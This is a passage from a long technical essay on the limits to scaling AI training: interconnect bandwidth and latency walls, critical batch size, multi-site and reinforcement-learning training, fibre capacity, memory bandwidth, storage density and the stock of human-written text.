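numbers received per chip. The exact value is 1.75 for 8 chips and 1.9999 for 16,000. Arranging the chips in a ring achieves this minimum. Switches that do some of the adding themselves can roughly halve the amount that the chips have to receive.

For a model with 405 billion parameters at 16 bits each, every copy receives about 1.6 terabytes of gradients per step. Adding more copies hardly changes that amount, but it leaves each copy with fewer tokens to process, so at some point exchanging gradients takes longer than the arithmetic.

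### The critical batch size

A larger batch gives more chips something to do and reduces the number of steps. It also makes the gradient more accurate, because random differences between tokens average out. Beyond the critical batch size, the gradient is already so accurate that more tokens per step hardly help. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula for this:

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise/b)

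Here b is the number of tokens in the batch, ΔL is how much one step reduces the loss, and ΔL_max is the reduction with an infinitely large batch. The noise scale, b_noise, measures how much gradients vary from token to token, and it equals the critical batch size. A batch of that size gets half of the maximum reduction. A batch a tenth of that size gets 9%, so increasing it tenfold is well worth the extra chips. A batch ten times the critical size gets 91%, which is less than twice the progress for ten times the tokens.

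The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because finding the remaining errors of a good model takes more data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that it should grow in inverse proportion to the loss that training can still remove. Combined with the Chinchilla scaling law, this means the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute, so a million times more compute would allow a batch only ten times larger. They present the inverse relation as a conjecture, and much of their result depends on it.

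### When bandwidth starts to waste chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated training runs of a simplified model. Each layer has two matrix multiplications, which account for most of the arithmetic in a real language model. The simulation ignores most of the remaining arithmetic and assumes that chips never fail, so its results are optimistic. The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, and the number of layers grows roughly as the 0.27th power of the number of parameters, a pattern taken from the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

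Every run has to finish in three months. Without a deadline there would be no limit, since a company could run a modest cluster for decades. For each size of run, the program tried every way of combining the four methods and picked the fastest. The aim was to find the size at which utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic speed that the run achieves, falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

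On Nvidia's H100, this happens at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Epoch AI's post about the paper gives the same figure, while the paper's abstract rounds it to 10²⁸. The threshold is slightly higher on the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A server of eight H100s does arithmetic about three times as fast as one of eight A100s but exchanges data with other servers only twice as fast, so its links become too slow to keep up with the arithmetic sooner.

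A short calculation gives the same answer. Suppose each server multiplies a square tile of parameters, d on a side, by the numbers for b tokens. The arithmetic is proportional to d² × b, but the traffic to d × b, so larger tiles need less traffic per operation. Arithmetic and traffic take equally long when

d = 4F/3W,

where F is the number of multiplications the server does each second and W is how many numbers it can receive each second. For eight H100s, F is 4 × 10¹⁵ and W is 2 × 10¹¹, so d is about 26,400. The server's memory also has to keep up, which takes about 590 tokens per tile.

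A model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on 20 tokens per parameter has 13 trillion parameters. Each server holds one tile from each of its layer's two matrices, so one copy of the model fills about 9,300 servers. With 100 layers, the pipeline stays full only if each server works through at least 200 pieces of the batch in turn. A batch of 4 million tokens, cut into pieces of 590 tokens, can therefore supply about 34 copies. Those copies fill roughly 310,000 servers, or 2.5 million chips, which could do 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. With more servers, each piece of work would be too small to keep a server busy.

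A company could still go past this point, but utilisation would fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would do about five times as much work. Cost is also likely to be an obstacle, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

Poorly organized communication between chips can slow down much smaller runs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of the Apertus model on up to 4,096 chips. Once the software worked reliably, communication became the main bottleneck, partly because the chips were sending many small messages, each with its own delay. The engineers merged these into fewer, larger messages. This kind of slowdown comes from software, so it provides little evidence about the limits that the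 simulation explores.

### The latency wall

Delays set a harder limit, because the steps of a training run have to happen one after another, and so do the layers within each step. The shortest possible duration of a run is

duration = number of steps × number of layers × delay per layer.

The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. Each layer needs two rounds of matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass, which calculates the gradient. If each round takes at least τ, the delay per layer is at least 4τ. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take τ to be 9 microseconds. About half of that is the shortest time in which they could get an A100 to complete any matrix multiplication, and the rest is network latency.

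Epoch AI's post works through an example with 120 layers and batches of 4 million tokens:

1. The delay per layer is 4 × 9 = 36 microseconds, so a step takes at least 120 × 36 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds.
2. Three months is 7.9 million seconds, enough for 1.8 billion steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the model sees 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has 3.7 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion.
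5. The training compute is 120N², or 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The paper uses 100 layers, which gives 2.3 × 10³¹. Its abstract rounds this limit to 10³¹, and its simulations give 2 × 10³¹. Adding chips would not raise the limit, because the extra capacity would sit idle. Present runs are far below it. When Falcon-180B was trained, one multiplication on one chip took about a millisecond, more than a hundred times the assumed delay.

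With N for parameters, T for the duration, B for the batch size and n for the number of layers, the limit is

N = TB/(80nτ).

Compute is proportional to N², so changing any of these four inputs by a factor of ten moves the wall by a factor of a hundred. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the example.

| Input | In the example | What sets it | Other value | Wall, in FLOP |
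|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay per multiplication | 9 microseconds | Engineering of chips and switches | 0.9 microseconds | 1.6 × 10³³ |
| Delay per multiplication | 9 microseconds | Speed of light across 100 metres | 0.33 microseconds | 1.2 × 10³⁴ |
| Duration | 3 months | Commercial judgement | 8.6 months | 1.3 × 10³² |
| Layers | 120 | Design of the model | 60 | 6.4 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | How the model learns | 1.1 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10³⁶ |

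The speed of light is the only part of this delay set by a law of nature, and it accounts for very little of the 9 microseconds. Light could cross a 100-metre hall in a third of a microsecond, even if every multiplication required the trip. The rest is a limit of technology, though perhaps one that is hard to reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present hardware could cut the delay by more than a factor of ten, because it would then be only a few times longer than a chip takes to read its own memory. Epoch AI adds that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware.

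The three-month deadline is a choice. Epoch AI finds that training times for leading language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about 8.6 months aren't worthwhile, because a company that started later could overtake them with better chips and methods.

Depth and batch size depend on how models learn. In the simulations, both grow with model size at similar rates, so their effects roughly cancel. Nobody has established that models have to get deeper at this rate, since the 2022 experiments behind the pattern did not test alternatives.

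### How large batches can get

Batch size matters most because its plausible range is so wide. Besides their cautious sixth-root rule, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph tried a relationship published by DeepSeek, in which the best batch size grows with about the cube root of compute. This change alone raised the compute at which utilisation falls by five orders of magnitude, from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They considered the DeepSeek relationship rather optimistic. A few days before their paper appeared, Zhang and colleagues published another formula, B = 17.75 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI calculates that with this formula utilisation would drop at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

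Later evidence also favours large batches. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* relies on 2025 work by Bergsma and colleagues, who found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Extrapolated to 2,000 trillion tokens, their results give a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, four times the roughly 280 million that Zhang's formula gives. Neither estimate is reliable at that size, because they differ so much and 2,000 trillion tokens is 60 times what DeepSeek-V4 was trained on. But DeepSeek-V3 had already used batches of up to 63 million tokens, 16 times the size in the worked example.

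If batches of 1.1 billion tokens work, latency hardly matters, because the table's figure of 1.2 × 10³⁶ FLOP would take more than 10²³ joules even at Rubin's peak 8-bit efficiency. That is about 200 times the energy the world uses in a year. In the paper's formula, a mixture-of-experts model that uses one eighth of its parameters for each token has a latency wall eight times lower, unless its batches can also be larger.

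### Larger racks

Hardware has also changed since 2024. Each H100 server in the simulation connects eight chips through NVLink, Nvidia's fast short-range link, while the later GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72. Epoch AI puts the rack's external bandwidth at 28.8 terabits a second, or 400 gigabits a second per chip. That is no more than an H100 has in the paper, although each new chip does 16-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast.

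The larger group more than makes up for this. In the paper's formula, the size at which utilisation falls is proportional to the square of the number of chips in a server, if the chips are otherwise the same. With Nvidia's specifications for the whole rack, 1.8 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second and 576 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, the formula gives about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times the figure for the H100. Like the original calculation, this assumes that exchanges within the rack take no time. The result is at least consistent with the paper's simulation of a hypothetical cluster in which all H100s were connected at NVLink speed, where utilisation fell at 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

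Better bandwidth alone cannot raise the figure much further. In the simulations, both connecting every chip at NVLink speed and cutting all delays tenfold raised it to 5 × 10³¹, but either change alone raised it far less.

### Training across several sites

Distance makes delays much longer, but when each site trains on a different share of the data, the sites need only one exchange per step. Google has trained this way for years. *Multicluster training* describes how Google trained Gemini on groups of 4,096 chips in several data centres, each group with one copy of the model. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

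Epoch AI analysed a much larger hypothetical run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, with a combined power of 10 gigawatts and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre connecting them. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active per token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. This would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training did. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run would have 1.8 million steps, and each could take at most 4.8 seconds on average for the run to finish in 100 days.

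Light travels through glass at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal needs 24 milliseconds to cross the whole network. Even in a vacuum it would need 16 milliseconds, and no technology can improve on that. Switches add less than a millisecond. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients amount to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, which a link of 6 petabits a second carries in 0.19 seconds. The whole exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of the step. Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

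Tensor parallelism across the same sites would be too slow. A model with 120 layers needs 480 exchanges per step, which would take 11.5 seconds at 24 milliseconds each. The plan works only because data parallelism keeps all the exchanges between layers within one site, where Epoch AI assumes engineers have already solved the coordination problems. Epoch AI's result is good evidence that distance need not prevent large training runs, but it does not test the limits that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found within a cluster.

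Other methods reduce the traffic between sites. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site could take up to 500 training steps on its own before the sites combined their changes. This cuts the traffic by up to a factor of 500 with only a small loss of performance. However, the calculation differs from ordinary training, and the performance loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as a 1.5-fold cut in compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, training would need six times as much compute for the same result.

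Such methods make training possible even over ordinary internet connections. Exchanging full gradients for DeepSeek-V3 at every step would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Developers have trained models of up to 40 billion parameters over the internet by communicating less often and sending numbers with fewer bits, although with about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. DiLoCo helps less with the latency wall, because each site still has to go through its own steps and layers in order.

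### How much a fibre can carry

Epoch AI's links of 6 petabits a second would each need about 120 pairs of fibres, at 51.2 terabits a second per pair. How much a single fibre could carry is a question that Claude Shannon answered in general form in 1948. The highest rate at which a channel can carry data without errors is

R = W log₂(1 + S/N),

where W is the range of frequencies in hertz, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. This is a law limit for a channel with a given frequency range and a given amount of random noise. Extra frequencies raise the rate in proportion, but extra power raises it only logarithmically.

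In 2024, a team led by Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) sent a record 402 terabits a second through 50 kilometres of standard fibre, using 37.6 terahertz of bandwidth. That is 10.7 bits a second for each hertz, or about 5.3 in each of the light's two polarisations (directions of vibration), which can carry separate signals. By Shannon's formula, this rate requires a signal at least 40 times stronger than the noise. Doubling the rate in the same bandwidth would require a signal about 1,600 times stronger than the noise. Brighter light cannot achieve this, because intense light changes the optical properties of the glass and distorts the signal.

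Ordinary glass fibre is transparent enough to carry data across a frequency range of about 60 terahertz. A future system that used all of that range and doubled the bits per hertz would carry about three times as much as the 2024 record, so a single core of standard fibre is fairly close to its limit.

But a cable can contain more cores. In 2023, NICT sent 22.9 petabits a second over a short distance through one fibre with 38 cores, each carrying three patterns of light. In 2025, NICT and Sumitomo Electric reported 1.02 petabits a second over 1,808 kilometres, through a 19-core fibre no thicker than a standard one. Companies can also lay more fibres. Epoch AI estimates that the material for all 120 pairs costs about $6,700 per kilometre, compared with $53,000 to bury the cable. So Shannon's limit raises the cost of long links slightly but does not limit the size of a training run.

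### Reinforcement learning

A growing part of training does not follow the pattern the 2024 simulations assumed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many trial answers, software scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The trial answers are independent, so the machines that generate them need only a recent copy of the model and send back only text. In asynchronous versions, the copy can be two to five steps out of date, so the machines can keep working while new parameters are in transit. Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 this way, with trial answers from more than 800 machines across the internet.

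This removes most of the traffic but introduces a different delay. A model generates its answer one token at a time, so extra machines cannot produce the later parts of an answer before the earlier parts are done. An answer of 100,000 tokens at 200 tokens a second takes more than eight minutes. If every training step had to wait for such an answer, about 16,000 steps would fit in three months.

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies the effect of batch size on a fixed set of chips. Doubling the number of answers generated at once can less than double the generation time, while it roughly doubles the time for the training that follows. In both tasks the paper studied, the learning curves were nearly the same for different batch sizes when the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size. A larger batch can therefore reach the same performance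 sooner when generating answers takes up much of the total time.

### The memory wall

Writing text is slow because of the link between a chip's arithmetic units and its memory. To produce one token, the chip has to read all the model's active parameters. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, describe the limit with a standard formula:

speed = the smaller of P and M × I.

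P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, M is its memory bandwidth in bytes a second, and I is the number of operations it does per byte read. Llama 3 8B takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and the chip has to read all of it to produce each token. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 210 tokens a second for a single user, although its arithmetic units could handle over 60,000. Serving many users at once helps because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. However, for every token, the chip also has to read the intermediate results stored separately for that user's conversation.

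Engineers call this imbalance the memory wall, and it got worse over several generations of chips. For every number an eight-chip server could read from memory, it could do about 280 multiplications with the V100, 400 with the A100 and 590 with the H100. The figure for the GB200 rack, based on its specifications, is about 625, only slightly higher than the H100's.

Moving data also takes energy. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) collects published figures for this in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

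| Operation | 45-nanometre chips | 7-nanometre chips |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit arithmetic operation | 3.7 | 1.31 |
| Reading 64 bits from ordinary memory chips | 1,300 to 2,600 | 1,300 |
| Reading 64 bits from high-bandwidth memory | not given | 250 to 450 |

Ordinary memory uses about 20 picojoules per bit, while high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in AI chips, uses 4 to 7 picojoules. Arithmetic became almost three times as energy-efficient between the two generations, but ordinary memory hardly improved.

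Lee and Bruck calculate that moving data in modern systems takes 200 to 1,000 times as much energy as performing an operation. They expect this ratio to reach perhaps 3,000 by 2030. They use the term "data gravity" for the idea that large, heavily used datasets should attract computation towards them. In their model, placing data and computation together could cut energy use by a factor of 30. They warn that otherwise physics, not algorithms, may limit the growth of AI.

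Their numbers do not support so strong a claim. They define the ratio for moving one bit one metre but calculate it from 64-bit memory reads over much shorter distances. Per bit, their figures give a ratio between about 3 and 16. The top of their range, near 1,000, is for ordinary memory. For high-bandwidth memory, the ratio is about 190 to 340.

More importantly, the ratio compares one memory read with one operation, but during training a chip uses each number it reads in many operations. At the energies in the table, an H100 reading memory at full speed spends roughly 105 to 190 of its about 700 watts on those reads. Data movement can still take most of the energy in other cases, such as generating text for a single user, or if one counts the energy used by wires inside the chip, which the CMOS limit already includes.

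This energy use reflects a limit of the technology, and none of it comes from a law of physics that applies to all memory. Lee and Bruck themselves propose a remedy, computing inside or next to the memory, but it is unproven so far. UPMEM claimed a twentyfold gain in efficiency for its memory chips with built-in processors, but a later evaluation on real hardware found energy savings of 11 to 20% on some database tasks and a 58% increase on others. Lee works for SK Hynix, a memory chip maker with a commercial interest in the subject.

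Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second (68 to 75 million in its sensitivity tests), and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year (4.0 to 4.5-fold). This rate is not comparable with the 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power of newly sold chips, because it tracks a running total since 2022, including the surge in sales of 2023, while the computing power figure tracks quarterly sales since 2024. Most of the growth in bandwidth comes from selling more chips, which does not change the balance between bandwidth and computing power within each chip.

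Many specialists expect that balance to improve. In *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), 30 researchers from universities and companies call data movement the dominant bottleneck, but aim to make AI training and use a thousand times more efficient within ten years. They hope to do this by stacking memory and processors in layers and designing models that need less computation. The estimated CMOS limit leaves room for only a 120- to 310-fold improvement over Rubin, so the rest would have to come from better models or a different kind of chip.

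## Storing datasets and models

Storage limits training much less than energy or communication does. A few dozen hard drives could hold all the text worth training on, and a model hundreds of times larger than DeepSeek-V4 would fit on about a quarter of a square metre of flash memory. Hard drives are probably within a factor of ten of the highest density their technology allows, but anyone who needs more space can buy more drives. Storage starts to limit training only for huge collections of video and other sensor recordings.

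### Datasets in bytes

One token corresponds to about four bytes of plain text, with a 95% range of 2 to 5, according to *Will we run out of data?* (2022). The usable stock of human-written text is very roughly 300 trillion tokens, so it takes up

3 × 10¹⁴ × 4 = 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or 1.2 petabytes. Forty 30-terabyte hard drives could hold that, or 28 of the 44-terabyte drives that Seagate (2026) now ships to cloud companies. Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), in *Data Storage Trends*, put the average price of disk storage in 2025 at about $15 a terabyte, which makes $18,000 for the whole collection, less than the price of one H100. The 33 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V4 come to only 132 terabytes.

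Compression reduces these sizes further. FineWeb-2, a collection of web text described in *EngGPT2* (2026), stores about 3 trillion tokens in 8 terabytes, or 2.7 bytes per token. Raw web pages are larger because they include code and metadata. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) puts Common Crawl, a large open archive of the web, at 5.9 petabytes for 2013 to 2024 and the extracted text at 751 terabytes. The raw pages would fit on about 200 drives.

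Images and video take more space. Trantham (2026), in *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era*, reports that people have created 5 billion images with Nano Banana and make 11 million videos a day with Sora 2. At an assumed megabyte each, the images would fill 5 petabytes, four times as much as the text. If each video lasts ten seconds and takes 5 megabits a second, a plausible rate for high definition, a year's output would fill 25 petabytes. Trantham works for Seagate, which benefits from large estimates, but these amounts are modest.

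A camera that records continuously at the same 5 megabits a second produces 20 terabytes a year. A million cameras would produce 20 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes), which would cost $300 million to store at 2025 disk prices. A billion would produce 20 zettabytes (20,000 exabytes), about twelve times the capacity of all the hard drives shipped in 2025. So storage becomes a noticeable expense at around an exabyte and a serious obstacle at around a zettabyte.

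Global forecasts show the same gap. Trantham expects people and machines to generate 527 zettabytes in 2029, while the National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultation on Archival Data Storage Technologies for the Intelligence Community* (2024) projects an installed storage capacity of about 26 zettabytes in 2030. Most of the data will therefore never be stored, although much of it is probably not worth keeping.

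### Models in bytes

At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 10¹⁵ parameters takes up one petabyte. Good flash memory holds about 30 gigabits per square millimetre, so the area is

8 × 10¹⁵ / (3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 270,000 square millimetres,

or 0.27 square metres. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, give a much larger area, about 250 square metres, but theirs is for 10¹⁸ parameters. The two results agree, since a thousand times as many parameters need a thousand times the area.

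Wright and colleagues propose building trained models into fixed hardware, such as a block of patterned glass. One of their reasons is that reading 10¹⁸ parameters from ordinary memory at a terabit a second would take 90 days. That calculation assumes one fairly slow link. An H100 reads its own memory 27 times as fast, and a large cluster has many thousands of chips reading at once.

A model needs more space during training because the software also stores running averages that it uses to adjust each parameter. Lockwood's *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training* gives a size of about 14 bytes per parameter for a checkpoint, a saved copy from which training can resume after a failure. At that size, each checkpoint of the largest model in the latency example, with 370 trillion parameters, would take up 5.2 petabytes, or about 120 of Seagate's newest drives.

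### Magnetic disks

A hard drive stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains that all point the same way. At 3 terabits per square inch, a patch measures only 21 by 10 nanometres. Smaller patches need smaller grains, and heat can flip a grain that is too small. The energy needed to flip one is KV, where V is its volume and K measures how strongly the material holds its direction. The flipping rate falls exponentially as KV/k_BT rises, and engineers require

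KV/k_BT > 60

to keep data safe for at least ten years. Halving the volume of a grain at this threshold would make flips about ten trillion times as frequent.

The best current material is an iron-platinum alloy with K of about 7 million joules per cubic metre. At room temperature, the smallest stable grain would be a cube 3.3 nanometres on a side. In practice, grains smaller than about 4 nanometres lose the crystal structure that makes them stable (Tozman, Isogami and colleagues, 2023, *Multi-level recording in dual-layer FePt-C granular film for heat-assisted magnetic recording*). An ordinary write head also can't reverse the alloy's magnetization at room temperature, so Seagate's drives heat each spot with a laser while writing to it.

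Heating causes errors of its own. Evans, Chantrell and colleagues (2011), in *Thermally induced error*, calculated how often a hot grain ends up pointing the wrong way:

error rate = exp(−2μB/k_BT),

where μ is the strength of the grain's magnetism and B is the field from the write head. Smaller grains have a smaller μ and therefore more errors. With a field of 1 tesla and one grain per bit, Evans and colleagues concluded that disks could reach 15 to 20 terabits per square inch.

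This range looks optimistic. Their formula, with their main values for heated writing, gives about 13 terabits if the drive can correct one wrong bit in a hundred, and about 5 if it can tolerate only one in a billion. The result is sensitive to the writing temperature and would rise with a stronger write field, so this is a technology limit. Disks have already passed at least one predicted limit.

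| Disk design | Terabits per square inch | Multiple of the 2025 value |
|---|---|---|
| Densest disk on sale in 2025 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Grains of 4.3 nanometres | 4 | 1.9 |
| One grain per bit, from numerical calculations | 10 | 4.7 |
| One grain per bit, limit from Evans and colleagues | 15 to 20 | 7 to 9 |

Nobody can yet make disks with one grain per bit cheaply enough to sell. Tozman and colleagues instead stacked two magnetic layers that respond at different temperatures, so that one spot can take three or four values rather than two. The layers in their film could switch separately, but the grains averaged 12.7 nanometres, much too large for a dense disk, and the team tested writing only by heating the whole film and by simulation.

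The National Academies report that disk density grew by about 39% a year in the 2000s but by only 7.6% a year from 2009 to 2018. Lauhoff and Shahidi give 8.5% a year for 2012 to 2025, although another of their charts shows about 11%. At 8.5%, density doubles every eight and a half years, and disks would take 24 to 27 years to reach the range that Evans and colleagues calculated. Laser-heated drives might speed up this growth, since Seagate aims to go from just over 4 terabytes per disk to 10. But Seagate took 14 years to get from a laboratory demonstration of this method to large shipments, according to *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026).

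### Flash and DNA

A flash cell stores data as trapped electrons, and the amount of charge represents the value. The smallest cells in older, flat chips held only about 80 electrons. Storing four bits in such a cell would require 16 distinguishable charge levels, about five electrons apart, and electrons slowly leak out. Manufacturers avoided this problem by making the cells larger again and stacking them in layers.

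Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) describes a chip with 332 layers, four bits per cell and 37.6 gigabits per square millimetre. That is 24 terabits per square inch, eleven times the density of the best disk of 2025, although each layer is far less dense than a disk. Storing a fifth bit per cell would double the number of charge levels to 32 but add only 25% more data, so most of the remaining gains have to come from more or thinner layers.

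TechInsights' *3D NAND* projects that a chip with a thousand layers would store 100 gigabits per square millimetre, 2.7 times the density of Kioxia's chip. Flash would reach that density in less than four years at the recent growth rate of 31% a year. No law of physics sets a maximum number of layers, but each one adds to the manufacturing cost. In *The success story of NAND Flash memory*, the research institute imec expects the present cell design to stop improving by 2030 and a new one to replace it.

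DNA stores information in a sequence of four chemical bases, so each base can hold at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In 2017, Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski achieved about 1.6 bits per base, which can improve by a factor of only about 1.3. But the bases are so small that a gram of double-stranded DNA could in principle hold about 230 exabytes, and one copy of all 300 trillion tokens would weigh about 5 micrograms. Writing and reading DNA is still slow and very expensive. Lauhoff and Shahidi see no viable alternative to tape, disk and flash within ten years.

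The Bekenstein bound is the physical limit on how much information a region of a given size and energy can contain. For an object with the mass and size of a hard drive, the bound is about 10⁴² bits, more than 27 orders of magnitude above the 3.5 × 10¹⁴ bits that a 44-terabyte drive holds.

### How much a model can memorise

A model can memorise much less information than its file size would allow. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small language models on random tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li found that models can store 2 bits of factual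 knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter is stored in 8 bits.

These measurements give a rough size for a model that could memorise all 300 trillion tokens. Under the refitted scaling law, the part of the loss that no model can remove is 1.82 nats per token, or 2.6 bits. A model would therefore have to memorise about 8 × 10¹⁴ bits, which takes 220 trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each or 390 trillion at 2 bits. At one byte per parameter, either model would take up less space than the text. Training the model would be much harder than storing it. One pass through the text would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP even for the smaller model, 800 times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

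But a useful model doesn't have to memorise its training data. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on this dataset would have 15 trillion parameters, enough to memorise at most 7% of it. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, the models began to generalise once the dataset exceeded the models' capacity. The researchers suggest that a model without room for every example has to learn what the examples have in common.

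Researchers now dispute whether a model's capacity grows in proportion to its number of parameters. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models on up to 49,920 random facts and searched for the smallest model that could learn each set perfectly. They found that the number of facts a model could learn grew exponentially with its width, which is the length of the list of numbers it uses for each token. They argue that earlier researchers trained their models too briefly and tuned the settings too little.

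The slowly growing parameter count in their result excludes the table with one row of numbers for each word or name, which grew with the number of facts in their experiments. Their experiments also do not show whether the pattern holds for models millions of times larger. In any design, a 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits, so a model cannot store unlimited information in a few parameters. This limit is about 4.4 times the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured.

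### Storage traffic during training

Reading 1.2 petabytes of text over three months takes an average of 150 megabytes a second for the entire cluster, which a single modern hard drive can manage. Storage companies often claim that expensive chips sit idle while they wait for data, but for text this is hard to believe. Even an exabyte of video, read over the same period, would need only 127 gigabytes a second.

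Lockwood, who works for the storage company VAST Data, studied how real training runs use storage. His abstract describes 85,000 checkpoints, data loads and restarts across 40 training runs, while his slides cover 931 training jobs on 22 clusters, for models of 36 billion to 1.3 trillion parameters. Jobs typically read heavily once, at the start, when they load a saved model. He found no regular reading after that and calls data loading "a trickle at best". He explains that servers can first copy their share of the dataset to their own disks and then read it from there.

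Saving checkpoints puts more load on storage, and 86% of the jobs wrote harder than they read. The chips stop only while they copy a checkpoint to memory or disks inside their own servers. Shared storage then receives it in the background, which delays nothing as long as one checkpoint finishes before the next begins. The required speed is

write speed = checkpoint size / (interval × overlap),

where overlap is the fraction of the interval spent writing. The median job took about 11% of the interval, and the slowest took 86%, so none reached the point where shared storage would hold up training.

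With Lockwood's suggested values, an interval of ten minutes and an overlap of 10%, DeepSeek-V4 would need to write about 370 gigabytes a second, and the model with 370 trillion parameters would need to write 86 terabytes a second. One storage system in his slides writes 2 terabytes a second and draws 217 kilowatts. The larger model would need 43 of these systems, which would draw about 9 megawatts in total. The chips for its training run would draw at least 200 gigawatts, even at Rubin's peak 8-bit efficiency.

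Lockwood's records cover only shared storage, so they cannot show whether chips sometimes wait for disks inside their own servers. He also identified training jobs by their regular checkpoints, so he may have missed jobs that save checkpoints irregularly. Still, commercial bias seems unlikely to explain his conclusion that customers need less reading speed than vendors claim, since it does little to help his employer sell faster systems.

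### The memory-chip shortage of 2026

Storage has nevertheless become harder to buy. Borecraft, a small hardware site, reports in *Kioxia ramps 332-layer NAND as Samsung and SK Hynix pull back* that Samsung is cutting its flash production by about 4.5% in 2026 and SK Hynix by 10%. Both companies are moving capacity to high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, which earns them more. According to the same article, contract prices for flash rose by 70 to 75% in the second quarter. Hard drives are scarce too. TweakTown reports that Seagate has allocated most of its high-capacity drives through 2028. Watts and Barr (2026) list the cost and availability of equipment among the Library of Congress's challenges and attribute the problem to demand from AI.

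This is a supply limit. Kioxia and Seagate both presented their densest products during the shortage, so the technology was still improving while prices rose. More factories would relieve it, although they take years to build. The extra cost is small for text datasets. At the 2025 average of about $66 a terabyte, 1.2 petabytes of flash cost about $80,000, and a 75% increase would bring that to $140,000.

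## Sensing: how fast new data can be gathered

If training datasets keep growing at their past rate, developers will use up the useful text on the public web around 2028. That limit comes from how much people write, not from physics. When a system has to learn from new measurements, physics limits how much each one can reveal. Slow processes also produce data slowly, however many sensors record them. And because weather is chaotic, even much better measurements extend forecasts by only a few days.

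### The stock of human-written text

*Will we run out of data?*, by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, compares the amount of text on the web with the growth of training datasets. Its 2024 revision starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, which at four bytes per token gives

2.5 × 10¹¹ × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

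The paper draws each of these factors from a probability distribution and gets a somewhat higher median of 510 trillion. As a check, it uses the number of internet users to estimate how much text people have ever put online. This estimate includes private posts and messages, so it is an upper bound.

| Source | Trillions of tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
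| Whole web, including private text | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 | not given |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 | not given |

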